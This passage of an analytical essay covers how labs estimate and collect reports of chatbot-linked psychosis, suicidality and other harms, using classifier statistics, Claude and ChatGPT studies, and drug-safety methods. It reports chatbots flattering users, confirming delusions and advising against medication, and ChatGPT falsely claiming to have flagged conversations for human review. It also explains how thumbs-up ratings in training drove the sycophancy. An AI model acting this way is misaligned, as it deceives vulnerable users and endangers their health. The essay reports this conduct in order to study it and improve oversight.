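OpenAI says these conversations are extremely rare and correctly warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. The effect is larger than most readers would expect.

In a hypothetical group of a million users, 0.07%, or 700 people, actually show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier examines all million. Its recall, the share of the 700 that it flags, is 90%, so it finds 630 and misses 70. Its specificity, the share of the other 999,300 users that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags about 999. Despite the high specificity, only 630 of the roughly 1,629 flagged users show signs of psychosis or mania, so the classifier's precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 39%.

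A lab that published the flagged share as it stood would report 0.163%, more than double the truth. If it knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. The flagged share is the sum of the true cases that the classifier finds and the false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

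**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this gives (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000629 / 0.899, or about 0.07%, which matches the true rate.

However, the lab has to know the specificity almost perfectly. In the table below, the true prevalence is 0.07%, recall is 90%, and the lab believes that specificity is 99.9%. Only the true specificity changes.

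| Real specificity | Share of users flagged | Lab's corrected estimate | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0.213% | 0.126% | about 1 million |
| 99.90% | 0.163% | 0.070% | 560,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.113% | 0.014% | about 115,000 |
| 99.97% | 0.093% | below zero | none |

If the lab underestimates the classifier's false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, the estimate rises from 0.070% to about 0.13%, almost double the true figure. If it overestimates the rate by the same amount, the estimate falls to a fifth of the true figure, and a slightly larger overestimate makes the formula return a negative number of people. Errors in recall matter much less. If the lab assumes recall is 90% when it is really 80%, the estimate falls only from 0.070% to 0.062%.

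It is hard to judge how much this affects OpenAI's figures, because the company published no recall, specificity, sample size or margin of error. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation, which reported that Johannes Heidecke's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI has not explained how it converted conversations into a share of weekly users, or whether 0.07% is the share flagged or a share corrected for errors.

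If 0.07% is simply the share of users flagged, false alarms can be at most 0.07% of users, so specificity must be at least 99.93%. The true figure could still be well below 0.07% if many of the flags are false alarms. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, which suggests the true figure is lower. It could also be higher if the classifier misses many people who never state their symptoms plainly. The estimate is good evidence that the number of people is large, but weak evidence that it is 560,000 rather than, for example, 300,000 or a million.

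### How to check an estimate

Checking specificity by having people read conversations known to be harmless and count the false alarms takes a great deal of reading. In 20,000 harmless conversations, a classifier with 99.9% specificity produces about 20 false alarms and one with 99.85% produces about 30. Chance alone can turn an expected 20 into nearly 30, so even with 20,000 readings it would be hard to tell apart two classifiers whose estimates differ by almost half a million people.

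It takes less work to measure precision directly by having clinicians read conversations from a random sample of flagged users. The lab can then estimate the share of users affected by multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall, without knowing the specificity. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 flagged users would give a precision of 39%, plus or minus three percentage points.

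Recall is then harder to estimate, because someone has to find the affected users the classifier missed. In the example, these are 70 of the 998,371 unflagged users, or about one in 14,000. With a plain random sample, clinicians would spend nearly all their time reviewing unaffected users. The lab can avoid much of this with a stratified sample, in which it sorts users into bands by classifier score, reviews a larger share of users in the high bands, and weights the results by the size of each band.

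Here is an invented example with the same million users:

| Score band | Users in band | Users read | Signs found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 500 | 150 | 600 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 100 |
| Low | 948,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 700, or 0.07%, could be too low, because finding no cases among 2,000 people in the low band does not prove that the band has none. By a standard rule of thumb, after *n* readings with no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 2,000 readings that is 0.15%, or about 1,400 people in the low band, twice as many as the clinicians found everywhere else. Reducing that upper limit to below 100 people would take about 30,000 readings. A lab might have a language model do most of these and clinicians check the doubtful ones, but it would then have to measure the model's errors as well.

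An estimate of how many users are affected needs a confidence interval, a range that reflects chance variation in which users were sampled. The interval should also account for uncertainty about recall and precision.

Clinicians' labels can also be unreliable. Two clinicians should read each case separately, without seeing the classifier's score, and the lab should publish how often they agree. Even then, they have only the text and can't ask the user questions. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* points out that psychiatrists make an exception for widely held ideas. They consider someone who fears an attack by demons delusional, unless many people in that person's culture share the fear. A clinician who has only a chat log may not know the user's culture, and ChatGPT has users almost everywhere.

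To compare one period with another, the lab has to use the same written definition, classifier, threshold and sampling method in both. When it eventually switches to a better classifier, it can run the old and new ones on the same batch of conversations to see how much of any change in the estimate comes from the new classifier.

### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic has published several measurements from Claude, using its privacy-preserving system Clio. Google, Meta, Character.AI and xAI do not appear to have released comparable figures on their users' distress.

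The earliest of Anthropic's studies is *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). According to its appendix, the study sampled 4,459,238 random conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude. It classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges that people enter for emotional or psychological reasons, including coaching, counselling, relationship advice, and romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Someone who asks how to handle a difficult sister-in-law would count as having an affective conversation, so the 2.9% measures what people use Claude for rather than risk.

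Anthropic later examined a million conversations and found that around 6% sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. The most common subjects were health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%). The 6% is about double the earlier figure for affective use, but the two percentages can't be used to show a trend because the later one includes questions about job offers and personal finance, many of which would not have counted as affective under the earlier definition.

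The closest counterpart to OpenAI's figures comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to estimate how often a conversation could "disempower" a user. In the paper's sense, a conversation disempowers users if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

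Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Typically, a user looks for confirmation of a belief, Claude confirms it, and the user builds on it. Some users believed that colleagues and intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 daily conversations of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

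The 0.076% figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed certain signs in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and rated what both Claude and the user said. Converting between the two units requires knowing how the conversations are distributed among users. If everyone has ten conversations a week and one conversation in 300 shows severe vulnerability, the share of users affected could be about 3.3% if those conversations are spread evenly. It could be 0.33% if a few people are in crisis in every conversation they have.

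Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had been harmed, which OpenAI did not report doing. They found that 0.048% of conversations showed a user who had adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052%). Another 0.018% showed a user who had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it wrote, and regretted it (0.016 to 0.021%). Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money. Sharma and colleagues note that the true rates are probably higher, because many people never tell the chatbot how things turned out.

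The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they cover only sampling error. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The validation results don't rule this out. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the "severe" ones. The screening step also missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations.

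There is direct evidence of at least one kind of false alarm. Among 539 conversations in the groups flagged for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, the second most common pattern was users demanding that Claude submit to them.

The overall rate also depends on what people use the model for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if nobody were safer. A lab can show when this happens by publishing rates for each subject along with the total.

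### Trends over time

Steven Adler led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024 and has become the best-known critic of its figures. He wants labs to publish such numbers regularly, because a single set can't show whether things are getting better. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that his New York Times essay appeared the day after OpenAI's post. She also quotes his earlier warning that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". The subtitle of OpenAI's post does advertise the 65 to 80% improvement. But the company also volunteered that over a million people a week talk to its product about suicidal plans, which a company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to do.

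OpenAI says that its tools change over time, so later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones but will still be important for tracking progress. A lab can deal with this problem by running old and new tools side by side. OpenAI also promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests of new models, which would show how the models' replies change over time but not how many users are affected.

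A lab may also be able to estimate how many users were affected in the past. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines more than a million words of conversations from May 2025, shared by Allan Brooks, a man whom ChatGPT had convinced he had to save the world. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the conversations, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. If an outsider can do this with one person's log months later, OpenAI could apply today's classifier to a sample of the older conversations it still holds. The sample would miss deleted conversations, and the people who delete theirs may not be typical.

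Sharma and colleagues did something similar, applying their ratings to conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They found that moderate or severe potential to disempower became more common, especially after May 2025. This is the kind of series Adler asks for, but it covers only people who chose to send feedback, and the researchers say a change in who did so could explain the rise. Labs also can't rely on users' ratings to find these problems, because conversations with more potential to disempower got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

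Calls for more data continued in June 2026, when Mills Rodrigo objected in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the companies' secrecy leaves the effects unknown.

### Comparisons with the general population

OpenAI gave no population rate to compare with its figures, so we can't tell whether 0.15% is high. OpenAI says that emotional distress exists in every society, so some users of any widely used product will experience it. That is surely right, but without a comparison, the figures are not evidence that ChatGPT makes people ill or that it is harmless.

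Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness showing that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in a given year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. These rates are a poor comparison for OpenAI's 0.15%, partly because they cover a year and OpenAI's figure covers a week. The yearly share of ChatGPT users showing signs could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed them every week, to close to 8%, if they were different people every week. The 12.6% figure also comes from asking young adults about suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI looked for explicit signs of planning or intent among users of all ages worldwide, and could count only those who chose to tell a chatbot.

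Researchers could make a better comparison by giving the same questionnaire to people who use chatbots heavily, lightly and not at all, matched by age and country. Even then, they would not know whether chatbots make people's health worse or people who are already unwell use them more.

### Signs and outcomes

OpenAI writes only of "possible signs" and "potentially heightened" attachment, and does not claim to have counted illnesses or suicide attempts. A weekly count of signs can also fall when a user gets worse. Dana, the invented user with bipolar disorder, might be counted during the nights when she writes about not sleeping. Once she is in hospital without her phone, she is no longer a weekly user, so the share of users with signs of mania falls very slightly.

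## Collecting reports from users, families and clinicians

The lab will learn that Dana is in hospital only if Dana, her sister or one of her doctors tells it. One of them has to connect the admission with the chatbot, find somewhere to report it, and then reach a person who understands what the report means.

### The routes into a lab

The shortest way to report a reply to OpenAI is the thumbs-down button under it. OpenAI tells users on its help pages to tap the button, select an issue, choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. This suits users who notice a bad reply and are well enough to report it. OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, for policy violations and illegal content. Reporters can provide links to the content and, if they think the content is illegal, name the law it breaks.

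Dana's sister could try the web form, but she would be reporting a hospital admission, and she may have no link to provide and no opinion about the law. If Dana had shared the conversation, her sister or her psychiatrist could report it without an account, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. UK users can also complain that OpenAI is not complying with the Online Safety Act. Relatives and clinicians can therefore write to the company, but these routes are worded for reports about content and compliance, not harm to a person. Other labs' arrangements may be better or worse.

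OpenAI tells people who use the web form to expect an acknowledgement. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this with an account in the name of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers reported 20 harmful replies and checked the girl's inbox for two weeks. They received one answer, after seven days, and it did not identify which report it was about. The test was small, and OpenAI may have treated 20 reports from one account as a batch.

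*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Steven Adler's findings on how OpenAI's support staff handled reports from Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had to save the world. Brooks wrote to them repeatedly, described his psychological harm in detail and included excerpts from the chats. Support staff sent largely generic replies, with advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the safety team.

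ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people at OpenAI would review the conversation. Even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims convincing enough to ask the company whether ChatGPT could now flag conversations for review, which it could not. A false confirmation may be worse than having no report button, because a user who believes that help is coming has less reason to look for it.

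Brooks was not the only one. In April 2025 a user in Pennsylvania complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT had claimed to be contacting human support every hour. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* is based on 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received over about a year. Many are unrelated to mental health, but a mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She had not told OpenAI because she could not find a contact number. The FTC removed personal details before releasing the complaints, so Gizmodo could not check them.

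Reporters and lawyers have had more success getting an answer. After Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Suing is a very expensive way to report harm, and few families will do it.

### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and relied on one that turned out to be misleading. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

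OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update passed the company's checks before release. Automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user reactions, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

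Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, employees had noticed the danger, but the launch process gave them no way to use what they had noticed to influence the decision.

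The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let users rate replies as good or bad, contributed to the sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added these ratings to the scores. Users tend to prefer agreeable replies, as Sharma and colleagues also found with Claude, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

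OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users started complaining online right away. By Sunday the company had decided to act, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It then promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the figures looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The list did not include a way for users or their families to report an injury.

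Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the sycophancy problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI went back to an update from late March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The restored version was one of them. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

### Fan mail as a warning

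One of the first signs was a wave of puzzling emails that Altman and other leaders received in March, before the bad update. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that this brought the behaviour to their attention.

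The people who wrote those emails were delighted, so a support team that sorted its mail into complaints and compliments would have filed the emails as compliments. These people would not have filled in a form headed "Report a harm" either.

According to the Times, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. This seems to conflict with the Raine family's claim that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's crisis as it happened, but both could be true if software scored the messages and nobody searched the scores.

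The company's own employees had some of the missing information. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave staff a talk about protecting vulnerable users. Afterwards, employees came up to him at lunch or wrote to him on Slack, and some described what family members or friends had been through. A lab with thousands of employees could collect more of these accounts by asking its staff for them.

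### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

The best collection of reports so far comes from the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal. It put a form on its website for people whose mental health had suffered after using a chatbot, and another for those close to them. Psychiatric researchers at King's College London analysed the answers from August 2025 to early February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). They started with 237 responses and removed duplicates, empty forms and those with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from other people, mostly parents, siblings, children and partners.

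Two raters with clinical experience read each account and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%), and in about half of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was the belief that the AI was conscious. The accounts also describe 39 hospital admissions, 31 lost jobs and four deaths by suicide, all four of which were reported second-hand.

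Before the third rater stepped in, the first two agreed about delusions in 70.8% of accounts, so they disagreed on roughly 54 of the 185. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, was 0.52:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two published figures imply that the raters would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance, and that they closed a little over half the gap between that and perfect agreement. This is moderate, and unsurprising when all they had was a short account written after the event. They agreed perfectly on deaths, but kappa was only 0.27 on whether the user had harmed somebody else. A lab that takes in reports can expect its staff to have similar trouble agreeing, and should count hard outcomes such as admissions separately from diagnoses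 made at a distance.

The two kinds of report differ a great deal:

| Present in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Symptoms still going on | 6.3% | 26.7% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis before the episode | 54.7% | 8.9% |

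People who have lost insight do not recognise that their beliefs may be a symptom. Someone who is sure he has made a great discovery sees no harm to report, or emails Altman happily about the discovery. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the gap, and it is a strong reason not to rely on users alone. Timing is another reason. All eight accounts that mention a recovery are first-hand, while relatives were much more likely to describe ongoing symptoms, when somebody could perhaps still help.

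Another possible explanation is that relatives write in mainly about the worst or most visible cases, as Morrin and colleagues also note. The forms also differed. Relatives had to answer a direct question about isolation, which probably raised that figure. They had no direct question about earlier diagnoses, which surely explains most of the last row. None of their 13 questions was directly about insight, so the wording is a weaker explanation for the gap in insight.

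Relatives are better witnesses to some things, but they almost never reported encouragement of harm, presumably because they had not read the chats. Of the 13 accounts about under-18s, 12 came from the young people themselves, so a lab that took reports about children only from their parents would have missed nearly all of them. Clinicians would also have missed many cases, since only 30% of the accounts mention that a health professional saw the person.

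Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that people who seek out a support group's website aren't a representative sample, and that nobody verified the accounts. (Two of the researchers have OpenAI funding for other work, and the head of the Human Line Project is a co-author.) They describe the results as preliminary signal detection, which cannot establish prevalence or cause. Where reporters gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That timing fits both the sycophantic versions of GPT-4o and the growth in use. Relatives were not asked for the model version or a transcript, so their answers cannot separate the two explanations.

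### Adding reports up

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suspect that OpenAI responded so quickly to its sycophantic update in April partly because likes and retweets on Twitter showed how many people had seen the same behavior. Examples spread because the sycophancy was easy to reproduce and often funny. Reddit threads about severe "spiritual delusions" described worse harm at about the same time but got no comparable response. Dai and colleagues accept that the delusions were also harder to fix than a bad update.

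They propose a permanent system, called aggregated individual reporting, so that detecting harms no longer depends on luck. Each scheme covers one AI system and lets the people affected by it, who may include users' families, report bad experiences. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive and acts when they show certain patterns. For ChatGPT, a user might send a transcript with a note, and OpenAI might roll back a model if many reports showed the same dangerous behaviour.

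Who runs the reporting system matters most. A lab knows when it changed the model and can change it back, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them to itself. A government agency or charity can go to the press or to court, but it would know little beyond what people put in their reports, and charities can run out of money. A hospital that buys an AI product falls in between, because it cannot alter the product but can tell its staff how to use it and complain to the supplier as a customer.

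Dai and colleagues' main example is VAERS, the US system for reporting harm after vaccination. Its staff look for events that follow a particular vaccine more often than expected, rather than treating a single report as proof. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and later analysis of VAERS reports suggested that the raised risk was limited to younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the complaints. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report defects, also tend to deal with one problem at a time.

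The more often a lab checks reports for patterns, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Suppose a lab checks weekly and sets its alarm threshold so that chance alone would trigger it one week in 20. Over a year in which nothing is wrong, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the lab checks. Dai and some of her colleagues built such a test in earlier work on finding groups that an algorithm treats unfairly. Doing the same with free text and many possible harms is still an open problem.

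They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, and they give good reasons to doubt that one would work. People may flood the system with false reports or never hear that it exists, and a lab has no obligation to act on the results. When the harm is serious, a lab would also have to answer individual reports, not just look for patterns across them. Waiting for a pattern makes sense when a lab is deciding whether to withdraw a model, but the mother in Utah wanted help for a son in the middle of a breakdown.

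### What incident databases can count

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

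They tested whether the databases could show a trend in one kind of harm, in which a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a near-tenfold rise. After they removed general articles about the problem and merged entries about the same event, one case remained for 2024, a suicide, and three remained for 2025, involving four harms in total.

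Most of the apparent rise came from the monitor counting the same case more than once. It processes articles in a four-day window, so a death, the lawsuit three months later and the anniversary feature can become three incidents. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* avoided this by giving each case an identifier and linking every article about the case to it.

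The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individual people, but a language model that estimated the number of harms behind each entry put the 2025 total at between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these came from two entries, a study of harmful chatbot characters and OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The model had wrongly counted OpenAI's estimate of warning signs as harms.

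The cleaned numbers are certainly too low. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm enters a database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI, records it and tells others, and the database then picks it up and judges it in scope. If half of all cases got through each of these six stages, under 2% would enter the database. It took five months for anyone to connect Sophie Rottenberg's death with AI. Dana's admission would probably never be connected with AI, and even if it were, no newspaper would report that a woman with bipolar disorder had gone into hospital. Reporting systems for medicines also miss most harms, but doctors at least know that those systems exist.

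Mengesha and colleagues estimated the trend from other data, chiefly OpenAI's 0.15% figure and estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. They calculate that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad reply from 2.4 million to 4 million. This would mean the share of bad replies fell from 60% to about a third. The direction of these changes is plausible, but the totals are probably too high, because the shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations and the 0.15% figure dates from late 2025. The databases are more useful for identifying types of harm than for estimating how often they occur.

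### A usable report form

A good form has to work for someone who knows only part of the story. Here is one possible design, with the answers Dana's sister might give:

| Field | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Is anyone in danger right now? | No, she is in hospital |
| Who are you, and how can we reach you? | Her sister; phone number |
| Who came to harm? | Woman, 41 |
| Which product and account? | The chatbot's name; Dana's email address |
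| What happened? (death, threat to life, hospital admission, lasting disability, loss of job, home or family, other) | Hospital admission |
| When did it happen, and when did you first notice a change? | 14 March; about two weeks before |
| What did the chatbot say? | Not known |
| Can you attach or link to the conversation? | No |
| What else might explain it? | Bipolar disorder, little sleep, may have stopped her tablets |
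| Has anyone else reported this? | Her psychiatrist might |

The form should require answers only to the questions about danger, product, event and contact details, and accept "not known" for the rest. If somebody is in danger, it should immediately show local emergency numbers and alert an on-duty staff member. The version for users should begin by asking about changes in sleep, work, relationships and medication, because people like those who wrote to Altman would answer these questions but skip one about harm.

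Anyone should be able to file a report without an account, including friends, clinicians, lawyers and coroners. A psychiatrist could give only the patient's age, the dates and the product until the patient consents to more. Because an angry former partner could use the form to harass someone, a report should never be enough by itself to close an account, and it should never give the reporter access to the chats. Three of the 90 second-hand reports to the Human Line Project came from ex-partners, and there is no reason to think that those were malicious.

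Dana's sister, her psychiatrist and later Dana herself might all report the same hospital admission. The lab should match reports first by account. If there is no account, it can look for reports with the same product, type of event and approximate age, dated within two weeks of each other. A person should then confirm the match. The lab should keep all three reports under one case number, because Dana knows what she read and her sister can add when she changed. A second admission in the autumn would be a new event in the same case. The lab should publish separate counts of people, events and reports.

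The lab can use Dana's email address to find the account and preserve a copy of the relevant conversations before anybody deletes them. Trained staff could review the copy under the same access rules as for flagged conversations, but Dana would decide whether her sister or her doctors may see it. If the lab finds no account, or Dana has already deleted the chats, it should keep the report open and record the reason. Researchers who study donated chat logs have an easier time because the users have already agreed to share them.

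The lab has to fill in the model version on each report itself, because few users know which one they had. The name on the screen isn't enough, since "GPT-4o" covered both the April update and the version OpenAI restored. Even the date may not identify the version, because two people writing at the same minute during an A/B test may get different models. The lab's servers should record the exact version behind every reply, along with the standing instructions and whether the memory feature was on.

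The sister should get a case number as soon as she files her report and, for a serious event, a message from a named person within a day or two. Later, the lab should tell her whether it found the conversation and whether it changed anything as a result, without sharing private details. The chatbot could offer a link to the form, but it must never claim to have filed a report unless the software has done so.

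If a lab records which version of the model each report concerns, it can calculate a rate for each version. Suppose that in one week it receives 60 reports of serious events from 98 million users of the old version and 12 from 2 million people who are trying a new one. The new version has six reports per million users and the old one about 0.6, a difference the lab could miss if it looked only at the total of 72. A short trial would still miss a delusion that takes two months to develop, so the lab has to keep comparing versions after the launch. It should compare them within the same week where it can, because one newspaper story can double the number of reports about both.

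## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a harm

A lab that receives 12 reports of serious events about a new model still has to find out whether the model contributed to them. Drug companies and regulators answer that question every day and have a routine for it. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the Montreal psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon traces the routine to the thalidomide disaster, in which doctors reported birth defects in babies before any formal study had confirmed the cause. Hudon thinks AI and mental health may be following a similar path.

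### From a report to a label change

A company can send regulators a case only if the report contains four elements: an adverse event, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. Under the European Medicines Agency's current guideline, a patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter may stay anonymous. A username alone is not enough, and neither is a statement that "a few patients" had delusions, since nobody can tie it to a particular person. Dana's sister would meet all four conditions, because she can report that a 41-year-old woman was admitted to hospital, name the chatbot and give her own phone number.

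Next, the company checks whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected, meaning that the product's label does not list it. Events that are both take priority, and under the US rule (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*) the company must report them within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must also investigate each of these cases and send anything new it learns within a further 15 days. It reports everything else in batches, quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that.

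Regulators collect the reports in large databases, such as the European Union's EudraVigilance and that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Staff could not read every report closely, so software flags events that turn up unusually often with one drug. As the European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX* sets out, reviewers then weigh the number of reports, the timing, possible mechanisms, other explanations, and what happened when patients stopped the drug or took it again. If the pattern still looks real, they treat it as a safety signal and investigate further. A signal usually requires more than one case, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*. The centre, which manages the World Health Organization's global database, judges a series of cases by criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965, including how strong and consistent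 the association is and whether higher doses do more harm.

Companies must also review the whole record periodically. In the US, each periodic report must contain an analysis of the period's 15-day reports and a history of what the company has done in response, such as changing the label or starting a study. If the evidence is strong enough, the product gets a new warning or leaves the market.

*Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) gives rofecoxib (Vioxx) as an example of pharmacovigilance at work. Its manufacturer withdrew the painkiller in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart problems. The example gives pharmacovigilance a little too much credit, since the decisive evidence came from a randomised trial. Heart attacks are common among the older people who took the drug, so one patient's heart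 attack was weak evidence against it. The birth defects caused by thalidomide, however, were so unusual that even a small cluster stood out. Mania and suicide are more like heart attacks in this respect, because they were common long before chatbots existed.

### How many harms go unreported

The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of harms. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and in the middle half of the studies this figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

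If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents five or six, and at 98% it represents 50. A regulator with 100 reports therefore can't tell whether the true number is nearer 600 or 5,000. Serious reactions were reported only slightly more often, with a median of 85% going unreported in 19 studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

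Clinician reporting probably works less well for chatbots than for drugs. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many drug signals begin when a clinician decides that an event is worth reporting. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist could not have made that decision because she did not know Rottenberg was using a chatbot.

Publicity increases the number of reports. Drug regulators call this stimulated reporting, and their guideline lists lawsuits and media coverage among the causes. If reports to a lab doubled in the month after a well-publicised lawsuit, the increase might come entirely from older cases that people had only just connected with the product.

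### Comparing the mix of reports

Regulators get around the unreliable totals by comparing proportions, a method known as disproportionality analysis. Suppose that a register holds 500 reports about chatbots:

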